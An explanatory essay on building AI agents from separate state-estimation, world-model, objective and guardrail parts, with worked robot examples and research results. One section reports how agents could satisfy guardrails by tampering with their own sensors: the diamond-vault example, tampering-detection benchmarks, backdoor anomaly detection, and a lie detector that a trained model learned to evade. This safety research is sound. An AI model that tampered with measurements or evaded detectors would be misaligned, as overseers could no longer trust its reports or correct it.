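# Decomposing AI agents into state estimation, prediction, objective and guardrail components for safety

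## What the parts of a decomposed agent are, and why they are separated

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and choosing an action. A delivery robot is an agent, and so is a program that books flights through a website. Engineers can train one neural network to turn sensor readings directly into actions, or they can split the job among several parts: one estimates the present state of the world, one proposes actions, one predicts their outcomes, one scores those outcomes and one enforces limits. An agent split this way is a decomposed agent. Its advocates argue that it is safer because people can inspect, redirect and limit it in ways that a single trained network does not allow.

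### The single trained policy

A policy is a function that maps observations or states directly to actions, without first comparing alternatives. It learns its behaviour in training, typically by imitating recorded examples or by receiving rewards for good results. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) classes such designs as reactive and argues that they respond quickly but are brittle when a task needs look-ahead or depends on something the sensors do not show.

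The bigger problem for safety comes when someone wants to change the agent's behavior. *Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the leading policies for robot navigation as "hard-coded" because nobody can easily add a rule such as "no left turns" after training. Such a policy can accept a picture of the destination as an input, so an operator can change where the robot goes, but not the rules it follows on the way. A designer could train a policy that also takes a distance limit as an input, but this only works for limits the designer thought of before training.

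### State, observation and the other terms

The state is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next. An observation is what the sensors deliver, which is usually incomplete and sometimes wrong. Researchers call this gap partial observability. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates it with a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, or a T-junction for an L-junction. If its policy uses only the latest observation, it does the same thing in all places that look alike, even if it should turn left in one and right in another. Some randomness in the policy helps a little, because it can get the robot out of a loop. But the robot needs memory, so Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which combines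 the last action, the new observation and the agent's previous estimate, and a policy, which acts on the result.

The estimator may output a state estimate, which is the agent's best single description of the world now, or a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states. For example, the office robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth. If the estimator output only its best guess, the robot would have no reason to stop and read a sign on the wall to check which floor it is on.

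A fully decomposed agent also splits the policy into parts. Its world model predicts the next state from a state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, adopts the same definition and keeps the reward and the choice of action outside the world model, though both use its predictions. The planner generates candidate actions and chooses among them by their predicted outcomes. The agent's horizon is the number of steps ahead it predicts. The task objective is the function that scores how well a predicted outcome fulfils the assigned task. A guardrail is any part whose only job is to keep actions or outcomes within stated limits. For a delivery robot, the task objective might be travel time and the guardrail a minimum distance from people.

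### One cycle of the agent

The parts work together in a loop.

1. The state estimator turns the latest observations into a state estimate.
2. The planner proposes a number of action sequences, each as long as the horizon.
3. The world model predicts the states that each sequence would pass through.
4. The task objective gives each predicted path a cost.
5. The guardrail strikes out every sequence that breaks a limit at any step.
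6. The agent executes the first action of the cheapest remaining sequence and discards the rest of it.
7. The loop starts again with new observations.

Control engineers know this as model predictive control, or receding horizon control. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, sets out its core as an optimisation problem that the controller solves afresh at every step. In simplified notation:

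$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} C(s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action at that step and $H$ the horizon. The state estimator supplies the starting state $s_0$, the world model is $f$, the task objective is $C$, and the guardrail is $g$, which is positive whenever a state breaks a limit. The planner does the minimising. Grüne's full version also lets the cost depend on the action, limits the actions themselves, and can add a separate cost and limit for the last state.

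The agent discards most of each plan because the later actions rest on predictions, and by the time those actions are due it has new observations to plan from. Replanning this often takes computation, sometimes too much. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) discusses a system that sequences aircraft landing at an airport, an early version of which was then on trial in Sydney. The wind can change while the system is still calculating, so constant recalculation may produce answers that are already out of date. However, a system that carries out its first plan to the end, whatever changes, may miss its objectives altogether.

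Their solution, the belief-desire-intention agent, separates beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are its information about the likely state of the world, stored in any form, not necessarily as a probability distribution. Desires are its objectives, which may conflict. Intentions are its current course of action, which it follows until something significant changes. Designers can set how readily it changes course. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, a "single-minded" agent drops a plan when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" agent also does so when its objectives change. This setting affects safety because a blindly committed agent would continue its landing sequence after a controller had given it a new objective.

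The formula also assumes that at least one available sequence stays within every limit, which may not be true. Worse, an action that is fine now can lead to a state with no permitted continuation. For example, a robot might enter an empty passage and then meet a person coming the other way, with no room to pass. Control engineers call the absence of such traps recursive feasibility. When the plan has no special limit on its last state, the most direct way to secure recursive feasibility is to confine the controller to a set of states that it can always stay inside. Grüne calls constructing such a set a very difficult task in general. The word "nominal" in his title refers to another assumption, that the mismatch between the model and the real system is small enough to neglect.

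### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a lobby where a person is standing, and its planner proposes three routes. Let $C(s_t)$ be 1 for each second before the robot arrives, so that its sum is the travel time. Let $g(s_t) = 0.8 - d(s_t)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the robot and the person, so that the distance limit is 0.8 m.

| Route | Travel time | Closest predicted distance | With a 0.8 m limit | With a 1.2 m limit |
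|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 s | 0.3 m | breaks it | breaks it |
| B | 55 s | 0.9 m | allowed | breaks it |
| C | 70 s | 1.5 m | allowed | allowed |

Route A is the fastest, but $g$ reaches 0.5 at its closest point, so the guardrail removes it. The robot then chooses B, which takes 55 seconds, over C, which takes 70. Suppose the building's manager decides that 0.8 m is too close and raises the limit to 1.2 m. The guardrail now removes B as well, and the robot takes C. This requires changing only one number, with no retraining, and the manager can see in advance that it will add 15 seconds to each trip. At a limit of 1.6 m, the guardrail would remove every route, so the designer must decide beforehand what the robot does in that case (most likely it stops and waits).

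If the limit is 0.8 m again and the state estimator places the person 0.3 m too far from route B, the agent predicts that B will pass the person at 0.9 m when it will actually pass at 0.6 m. Every other part works as specified. The world model predicts the robot's path correctly, the task objective adds up the seconds, and the guardrail allows the route because 0.9 m is above the limit.

The loop may still correct the error, since the robot gets a better view as it approaches and can swing wide. It can't do this if a miscalibrated camera is off by the same 0.3 m in every frame. A designer who knows that the error can reach 0.3 m might require an estimated distance of 1.1 m to ensure a real distance of 0.8 m. The robot would then take route C again, which adds 15 seconds, and the margin would be enough only if the error stayed within the designer's figure.

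### Where the design comes from

Model predictive control is the oldest of these approaches. Grüne traces it to a 1963 paper by Propoi, after which engineers reinvented it several times in the same decade. It became popular in the 1970s in chemical plants, where processes ran slowly enough for the computers of the day to keep up. The belief-desire-intention school brought a similar separation to software agents, with explicit stores for information, objectives and plans. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns the world model from its own experience, so nobody has to write down the equations; Chu and colleagues cite work from 1991 onwards. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sets out a proposal by LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for an agent of six modules whose world model would learn largely from watching the world. The proposal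 draws explicitly on all these fields except the software-agent school. LeCun's lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) describe the multistep version as identical to model predictive control.

### Four claims about safety

Advocates of decomposed agents make four claims that evidence could support or undermine. They say that people can inspect, change and test each part separately, and that the guardrail's limits hold whatever objective the agent has.

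Engineers can inspect a decomposed agent because the state estimate, predicted path, costs and guardrail decision are separate quantities that they can log. After the close pass in the lobby, the log would show the person 0.9 m from the route, but a tape measure would show 0.6 m, so the fault lies in the estimator. With a single policy, engineers could log the sensor readings and the action, but little in between. Nowaczyk makes the same argument for agents built around language models, where a trace of observations, plans and checks lets engineers find the root cause of a failure. Inspection is harder when the parts exchange latent states, which are learned vectors that represent the state inside a neural network, because engineers cannot simply read a distance off such a vector. Bar and colleagues partly get around this by decoding their model's predictions into images.

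The same team tested the claim about change on a small scale. Their planner searched for eight-step routes, covering two seconds, on data from robot journeys in surroundings like those in the model's training data. With no added rules, its trajectory error was 1.13, against 1.87 and 1.93 for two trained policies, so the more flexible planner was also more accurate there. They then added rules the model had never been trained on, such as going forward for five steps before turning for three. That rule shifted the final position by 0.36 and the heading by 0.61 relative to unconstrained planning, while making the robot turn first shifted them by only 0.03 and 0.20. The planned routes satisfied every rule, and Bar and colleagues call the loss of performance minor.

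It could not disobey, though, because the experimenters enforced each rule by setting the forbidden movements to zero. The result is decent evidence that a planner can find a reasonable route when its actions are newly restricted. Keeping a robot out of a forbidden place is harder, because the agent must first predict correctly where its actions will take it. The experimenters' formula has a term for unsafe states, but these rules did not test it.

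Engineers routinely test parts separately. A team can run the person detector on thousands of recorded images with no robot present, and check the guardrail against invented coordinates. Nowaczyk adds that engineers can strengthen a verifier without disturbing the planner, and can deploy an agent in stages, beginning with simulators or read-only access. But the team also has to test how the parts work together. If the detector's specification allowed errors of up to 0.3 m, the detector and the guardrail could both pass their tests and the assembled robot could still come within 0.6 m of a person. Nowaczyk similarly observes that hybrid agents, which combine a fast reactive layer with a slower planning layer, usually fail because the layers are poorly coordinated.

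The boldest claim is that the limits hold whatever the objective. LeCun describes guardrails as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and wants systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a network's behaviour. In the formula, $C$ does not appear in $g$, so replacing travel time with battery use changes how the planner chooses among the permitted routes but not which routes are permitted. A single policy has no separate list of permitted routes, and retraining it for a new task may disturb whatever caution the old training gave it. LeCun's guardrails are themselves costs, however, so a large enough task gain could outweigh them unless the design prevents it.

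Even a strict limit applies only to predicted states, and the objective strongly influences which states the agent visits. A robot told to deliver as many parcels as possible may find a short cut through a loading yard that is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the world model's training data. Bar and colleagues report that in unfamiliar surroundings their model gradually drifts towards scenes that resemble its training data, and that it has difficulty simulating pedestrian motion. If the model fails to predict that someone will step into the robot's path, the guardrail will measure the distance to the person's earlier position and approve the route.

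## Estimating the state of the world

In the lobby example, a 0.3 m error in the state estimate brought the robot too close to a person. A good estimator reduces such errors by combining many readings. It can also report how large the remaining error is likely to be, and a guardrail can use that figure.

### Predicting and correcting

Most state estimators are versions of the Bayes filter, an algorithm that updates the agent's belief after every action and observation. It first predicts how the last action changed the world, and then corrects the prediction with the new observation:

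$$\bar b_t(s') = \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s) \qquad\qquad b_t(s') = \eta \, P(o_t \mid s')\, \bar b_t(s')$$

Here $b_{t-1}$ is the old belief, $\bar b_t$ the predicted belief, $o_t$ the new observation and $b_t$ the corrected belief. The constant $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The filter therefore needs a model of how actions change the state and a sensor model, $P(o_t \mid s')$, that gives the probability of each observation in each state.

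The office robot that has lost track of its floor might assign 45% probability to the fourth floor, 45% to the seventh and 10% to the fifth, and then read a "7" on a wall sign. Its sign reader returns "7" 90% of the time on the seventh floor and 5% of the time on each of the other two. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.405 for the seventh floor, 0.0225 for the fourth and 0.005 for the fifth. After scaling these to sum to 1, the robot assigns 94% to the seventh floor, 5% to the fourth and 1% to the fifth.

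A distance can take infinitely many values, so the filter can't list them all. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, solves this problem for linear systems with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. In such systems the belief is also always Gaussian, so the filter only has to store its mean and variance.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a yard and must stay at least 8 m from a parked lorry. A second ago its belief about the distance had a mean of 11 m and a variance of 3 (in square metres). It has since driven 1 m towards the lorry, and possible wheel slip adds 1 to the variance. The prediction is therefore 10 m with variance 4. Now a range sensor with an error variance of 1 reads 8 m. The filter computes a gain, which sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the reading:

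$$K = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8 \qquad \hat d = 10 + 0.8\,(8-10) = 8.4 \text{ m} \qquad \sigma^2 = (1-0.8)\times 4 = 0.8$$

The estimate moves 80% of the way to the reading because the sensor is much more precise than the prediction. The new variance is lower than the sensor's variance alone because the prediction adds some information.

But the filter calculates this variance from the noise levels that the designer assumed, so it would be 0.8 whatever the sensor had read. Engineers therefore check each reading against the prediction. The difference between them should have a variance of 5 here, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 m. A reading of 8 m is unremarkable, but a reading of 1 m would be four standard deviations from the prediction and would suggest a fault. This check doesn't catch a constant bias like that of the miscalibrated camera in the lobby, because the estimate settles at the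 biased value and later readings agree with it. The filter also has to keep its history. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 stopped using her tracking history each time it reclassified her.

### Why a guardrail needs the belief

If the estimator passes only its estimate of 8.4 m to the guardrail, the guardrail lets the robot continue because the estimate is above the 8 m limit. However, the belief has a standard deviation of 0.89 m, so there is about a 33% chance that the true distance is below 8 m.

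A guardrail that receives the whole belief can apply a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation. For a Gaussian belief and a maximum risk of 1%, the rule is:

$$P(d < 8) \le 0.01 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat d \;\ge\; 8 + 2.33\,\sigma \;=\; 8 + 2.33 \times 0.89 \;\approx\; 10.1 \text{ m}$$

The robot now needs an estimate of 10.1 m to proceed, so the guardrail stops it when the estimate is 8.4 m. The extra 2.1 m allows for uncertainty, and a better sensor reduces this margin. With an error variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the robot would need an estimate of only 9.1 m for the same risk. With no reading, it would need 12.7 m.

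A designer has to decide whether the 1% applies to each step or to the whole plan. If it applies to each step of a ten-step plan, the risk over the whole plan could reach 10%. Allowing 0.1% per step keeps the total below 1%, but raises the required estimate to about 10.8 m at the same variance. This is often too cautious, because an error that lasts for several steps can cause violations at more than one of them, which makes the total risk less than the sum of the per-step risks.

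The bigger weakness is the assumption that errors are Gaussian. Real sensors sometimes fail badly, for instance when a beam bounces off a wet surface and the measured distance is wrong by several metres. If the designer trusts the variance but knows nothing else about the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that holds for any shape. That margin is 9.95 standard deviations instead of 2.33, so the robot would need an estimate of 16.9 m. The 10.1 m figure therefore depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption, which engineers have to check against real sensor errors, especially the rare large ones.

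### When engineers can design the estimator and the controller apart

A controller can ignore uncertainty without performing worse in one class of problems, where the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the penalty grows with the square of the deviation from a target. Under the separation principle, the best possible controller for these problems consists of a Kalman filter and a rule that treats the filter's estimate as the true state. Only the filter depends on the noise, and only the control rule depends on the penalty. This works because an action shifts the true state and the estimate by the same amount, so it cannot change the estimate's accuracy.

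This is the best theoretical case for a decomposed agent. One team can build the estimator and another the controller, and the combination is optimal without either team seeing the other's work. But a distance limit violates the conditions, because its penalty isn't quadratic. With an estimate of 8.4 m, the right action in the yard depends on whether the variance is 0.8 or 0.01. The teams can still work separately, but the estimator has to pass its variance to the controller along with the estimate.

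Even when the conditions hold, the "best possible" claim assumes that the model of the system is exactly right. Stability margins measure how wrong the model can be before the system becomes unstable. A quadratic-cost controller that measures the state directly has generous margins. For example, it remains stable when its actuators are half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger. John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* showed that no such guarantee survives once a Kalman filter supplies the state. Its example has two state variables, and with some choices of cost and noise, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed actuator strength makes the system unstable. Combining an optimal estimator with an optimal controller can therefore produce a fragile system, so engineers have to test the assembled system with deliberately wrong models.

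Hans Witsenhausen had found a different problem in 1968. His counterexample keeps the linear system, the Gaussian noise and the quadratic cost, but divides the decisions between two controllers that don't share their information. The first, the mover, observes a starting position exactly and can shift it, at a cost of, for example, 0.04 times the square of the shift. The second, the guesser, receives a reading of the new position with an error variance of 1, and the square of its error in guessing that position adds to the cost. If the starting positions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, the best linear rules have an average cost of about 0.96. If the mover instead shifts every positive start to +5 and every negative start to −5, the guesser can almost always tell the two apart despite the noise, and the average cost drops to about 0.40.

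The mover's action has become a signal, so designing the guesser's estimator requires knowing the mover's rule. The same problem can arise in a decomposed agent, for instance if the guardrail has its own sensor but cannot read the planner's memory.

Separation also fails when an action is worth taking for the information it yields. Suppose the robot in the yard has an estimate of 9.8 m with variance 0.8. The 1% rule requires an estimate of 10.1 m, so the guardrail blocks the robot. If the robot waits for another independent reading of the same quality, the variance falls to 0.44 and the required estimate falls to about 9.6 m. The robot may then proceed if its estimate has stayed near 9.8 m. As with the office robot and its wall sign, a planner that works only from state estimates has no reason to wait. To find a plan that includes waiting, it would have to predict how its own belief will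 change, as Kaelbling and colleagues' framework does, and this takes far more computation.

### What learned encoders leave out

The designer of a Kalman filter chooses the state variables. If temperature matters, the designer includes it, and the filter keeps an estimate and a variance for it even without a thermometer. Many newer agents instead use a learned encoder, a neural network that turns camera images into a latent state without a designer choosing the variables. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes this as the difference between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. If the training images don't reveal temperature, the latent state may not represent it at all, and then there is no variance from which to compute a safety margin.

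They tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. A latent safety filter, which replaces a proposed action when it predicts a failure, was supposed to lift the pan in time. With a colour camera and an infrared camera, it did so in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed in 85% of trials. The camera-only filter usually intervened early enough, and on average at a lower temperature than the filter with infrared, but its fallback action left the pan on the hotplate. Its training had not taught it that lifting the pan would help.

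The same team simulated a severe case of this problem. A vehicle starts on a hot surface and must leave before it overheats, but the colour camera shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the hot surface, because no failure is visible there. With infrared images added to its training and input, the filter learned to accelerate away.

Ordinary accuracy would have hidden from the designers how little the colour camera reveals about safety. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe moments in the wax task using the colour camera's encoding, and it was right 87% of the time. But unsafe moments were rare, and when safe and unsafe moments counted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The team also estimated that the colour camera removes about 22% of the uncertainty about safety,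 and the infrared camera about 80%. Designers can run this test before deployment, but they first need labels from an instrument that detects the hazard.

Infrared images can help even if the deployed robot has no infrared camera. When the team trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour input, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, it did so earlier and at more variable temperatures, since it still couldn't measure the heat.

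In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera could detect a spill once it happened, but could not show in advance whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. The team then used 50 recorded spills to set a stricter threshold for each model. With the new thresholds, both the camera-only robot and a robot with an added touch sensor spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with touch poured in 60% of trials and the camera-only robot in 18%. Calibration made the camera-only robot safer but also made it refuse most harmless pours. The wider margin in the yard involved the same tradeoff.

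An encoder can also lose a hazard that is plainly visible. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball moving through a maze with a block in its way. The block appears in every camera image of its part of the maze, but not in the ball's position and speed readings. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. They then compared three designs, each with a threshold meant to let through 2% of dangerous pushes.

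| Source of the filter's latent state | Scene pairs told apart | Block collisions let through | Safe pushes refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had left the block out of its latent state. Its training rewards accurate prediction of the next latent state, and an encoder can do well at that while discarding information that matters for safety. No filter that reads only this latent state can recover the block, however good its classifier is. A separate encoder can recover it because it reads the image itself, though it can't recover information missing from the image, such as the temperature of the wax.

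All three filters met the 2% target for dangerous pushes overall or came within sampling error of it. But the world model without safety labels let through 15.3% of block collisions. Its overall figure was lower because it also includes wall collisions, which can be predicted from the ball's position alone, so a safety team that looked only at that figure would have approved the model. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in a wall collision fell from 37% to 6%. This is good evidence for giving a guardrail its own state estimator, although Mootz and colleagues tested only one simulated environment, with a single training run for each of the two world models.

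Another approach is to restore some of the missing uncertainty. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement among their predictions as a failure in itself. This steers the robot away from situations unlike its training data. But it probably wouldn't have helped in the wax example, because a pan on a hotplate is a familiar sight and the predictions could all agree. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) note in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* that such a filter can only assure safety within the robot's own representation of the world.

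### Agents that can alter their own sensors

Sensors can be limited or faulty, but an agent may also be able to manipulate them, which gives it another way to satisfy its guardrail. If the guardrail checks a robot's estimated distance to a person, the robot can pass the check by keeping its distance or by turning its camera away. A planner that searches for the easiest permitted plan may well find that turning the camera away works, even though nobody intended it. In this case the agent's own planner corrupts its picture of the situation, but outsiders can do so too, for instance by planting text in a web page.

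*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard illustration. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted footage shows the diamond in place. One such plan lets a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system predicts the footage accurately, but people who see it would think the diamond is still there.

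A Bayes filter with a complete sensor model would handle this case. If its state includes whether something is blocking the camera, it gives no weight to footage recorded after the photograph goes up. But the designer would have to anticipate every way of interfering with every sensor. The report discusses whether training could do this instead. The predictor may need to represent the theft internally to predict the footage well, so one could train a second network, called a reporter, to use that representation to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

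People can only supply training answers for cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that describes the actual diamond and a reporter that describes what a person would conclude from the footage give identical answers. They differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when the answer matters. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies the general problem that, when a shortcut matches the right answer throughout the training data, the data can't show which one a network should learn. The paper proposes learning a set of concepts instead of a single one, and tries the method on a tampering benchmark.

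### Attempts to detect tampering

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created that benchmark. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond object in a list called the vault, and a "robber" and a "protector" then run several lines of code. Three measurements check the highest shine value in the vault, the highest hardness value, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. In a faked success, the diamond is gone but all three checks still pass, perhaps because someone left an equally hard rock and rewrote the function that prints the contents.

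The detectors could learn from simple programs without tampering and from harder programs with unlabeled tampering. Each detector's score was how often it ranked a real success above a faked one, so guessing scores 0.5. One method looked for programs in which the measurements disagreed. A failed attempt at tampering often fakes some measurements but not others, so these programs show what tampering looks like.

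On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines but did worse than a detector trained on the true answers. On a more realistic task, judging whether a function that passes its tests is correct, the new methods did worse than the baselines. The researchers wrote the tampering by hand or prompted a language model to produce it, so the experiments don't show how an agent would tamper if it had learned to do so in training. In a comment on *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection*, a LessWrong post about the project, a reader questions the setup, arguing that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks.

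Later work mostly looks for signs that a network is producing its output in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested this on models that had learned to behave abnormally when a certain name appears in the prompt. The results varied widely across models and tasks. On questions about population, the average score was 0.91 for a Mistral model and 0.49, no better than guessing, for a Meta model. On addition, it was 0.86 for the Mistral model and 0.93 for the Meta model. Even the high scores may be misleading, because a detector could get a perfect score in the original version of this task just by spotting the name, as EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* points out.

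*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the strongest figures. The method makes many small changes to a network's weights and records how each change affects the network's error on trusted examples and on a new case. If the errors rise and fall together, the network is probably handling the new case normally. The method scored above 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a trigger switches on. It worked even when the model's internal activity had been disguised to fool other detectors.

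This is impressive, but a backdoor is easier to detect than tampering in the vault, because someone has added it to a network that otherwise works normally, and the trusted examples don't contain it. Tampering that an agent learned as part of how it ordinarily completes tasks might not stand out in this way, particularly if some of the trusted examples included it.

Detection also becomes harder when the network's training works against the detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads from a model's internal activity which answer it recognises as correct, even when it outputs a different one, which is close to what the vault's reporter would have to do. The researchers then trained a model to defeat the method, and it did. They limit their safety claim to models that are not adversarial to the detector. An agent could fall outside that limit without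 anyone planning it if its developers used the detector's results as a training signal, because this would reward the agent for tampering in ways the detector misses.

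## Predicting the outcomes of actions

Even a perfect state estimate would describe only the present. The world model predicts the distances that the guardrail checks along each route, so an error in the world model can make the guardrail's checks wrong, just as an error in the state estimate can.

### Three kinds of world model

Engineers can write a world model by hand. For a wheeled robot at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\theta$, speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$, a simple version with a time step of $\Delta t$ is:

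$$x' = x + v\,\Delta t\cos\theta \qquad y' = y + v\,\Delta t\sin\theta \qquad \theta' = \theta + \omega\,\Delta t$$

A model built from physical equations needs only a few measured constants and no training. Each variable has a physical meaning, so engineers can usually find out why a prediction failed. For example, a robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² stops within 0.5 m. If a wet floor halves its braking, the robot needs 1 m, and the engineers only have to correct one constant. However, nobody has reliable equations for how a pedestrian will walk or what a website will do after a click.

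A learned latent model replaces the equations with a neural network. The network learns from recordings of actions and their results to predict the next latent state, given the current one and an action. It can model things that are hard to describe in equations, such as how cloth folds, but its output is a long list of unlabelled numbers.

A language model can also predict outcomes. It takes a written description of the situation and a proposed action, such as clicking "Delete all", and writes a description of the result. Chu and colleagues list planning, web interaction and simulated social settings among the uses of such models.

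| World model | Input | Output | Training | How a guardrail reads the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written equations | Named quantities and an action | The same quantities one step later | None, apart from measuring constants | Directly |
| Learned latent dynamics | Latent state and an action | Next latent state | Recordings of actions and their results | Through another trained network |
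| Language model | Text about the situation and an action | Text about the result | Large collections of text | By interpreting the text |

Designers can combine learned predictions with ones calculated by a fixed rule. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) describes a robot model that uses a neural network to predict what the cameras will see. But where an action is defined as a change in the arm's position, the model adds that change to the old position to get the new one. A guardrail on the arm's position could use that sum and ignore the latent state.

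Chu and colleagues also distinguish models that predict a single step from models that can chain many steps while following the laws of their domain. A guardrail usually needs the second kind, because a route may look fine for five steps and pass too close to someone on the sixth.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun proposed a type of latent model called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) for his agent. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built one at Meta for robot arms.

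1. They hid parts of video clips and trained an encoder, together with a temporary predictor, to fill in the latent representation of the hidden parts. The training data included over a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions.
2. They froze the encoder, so that later training could not change it. For each camera frame it outputs a 16 × 16 grid of patches, with 1,408 numbers per patch.
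3. They trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. The predictor outputs the latent state of the next frame.
4. To carry out a task, the agent encodes a picture of the goal. Its planner then looks for actions whose predicted latent state is closest to the goal's.

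The finished model is V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for action-conditioned. In simplified form, the predictor's loss for one step is:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert P(z_t, s_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert_1 \qquad \text{where } z_t = E(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the camera frame, $E$ the encoder, $z_t$ the latent state, $s_t$ the position of the arm, $a_t$ the action and $P$ the predictor. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers.

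The loss compares latent states instead of images because much of an image is unpredictable. A model that has to predict every pixel spends effort on the exact position of each leaf on a tree, while a JEPA can omit such details. Comparing only latent states also seems to help with planning. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) reports that its model's success rate at pushing a block into position fell from 96% to 86% when the model also had to reconstruct images.

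But the freedom to leave things out creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every image, the predictor can output that vector every time and the loss is zero. The model is then useless, because every action appears to lead to the goal, and a guardrail that uses its latent states would produce the same output in every scene.

To prevent collapse in the video stage, Assran and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the targets, and the training step adjusts only the side that makes the prediction. Researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why this works. In the robot stage the encoder is frozen, so it cannot collapse.

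LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together from scratch and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

SIGReg projects a batch of latent states, $Z$, onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve. If the encoder has collapsed, every projection is a single spike and the penalty is high. The weight $\lambda$, normally 0.1, is the only setting that needs tuning, whereas the closest earlier method had six.

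A latent state that has not collapsed can still leave out information that matters. Maes and colleagues trained small networks to read physical quantities from the latent states of a simulated arm moving a cube. The correlation between the recovered and true values was at least 0.99 for the cube's position, but at most 0.16 for the direction it faced. The two rival models they tested also did badly on direction. A guardrail on this latent state could limit where the arm puts the cube, but not which way the cube faces. Some latent models, such as the game-playing program MuZero, also learn from the task's rewards, which changes what information they keep.

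### Success rates on robots and in simulation

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a trained policy they had adapted using recordings from the same dataset.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
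| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that an agent with a separate world model can do new tasks in new places better than at least one trained policy. The exact figures are less certain, because an 80% success rate over 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. In the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the agent pictures of two intermediate stages, so it never had to plan the whole task. The trials measured only whether the arm finished its task, so they provide little evidence about safety.

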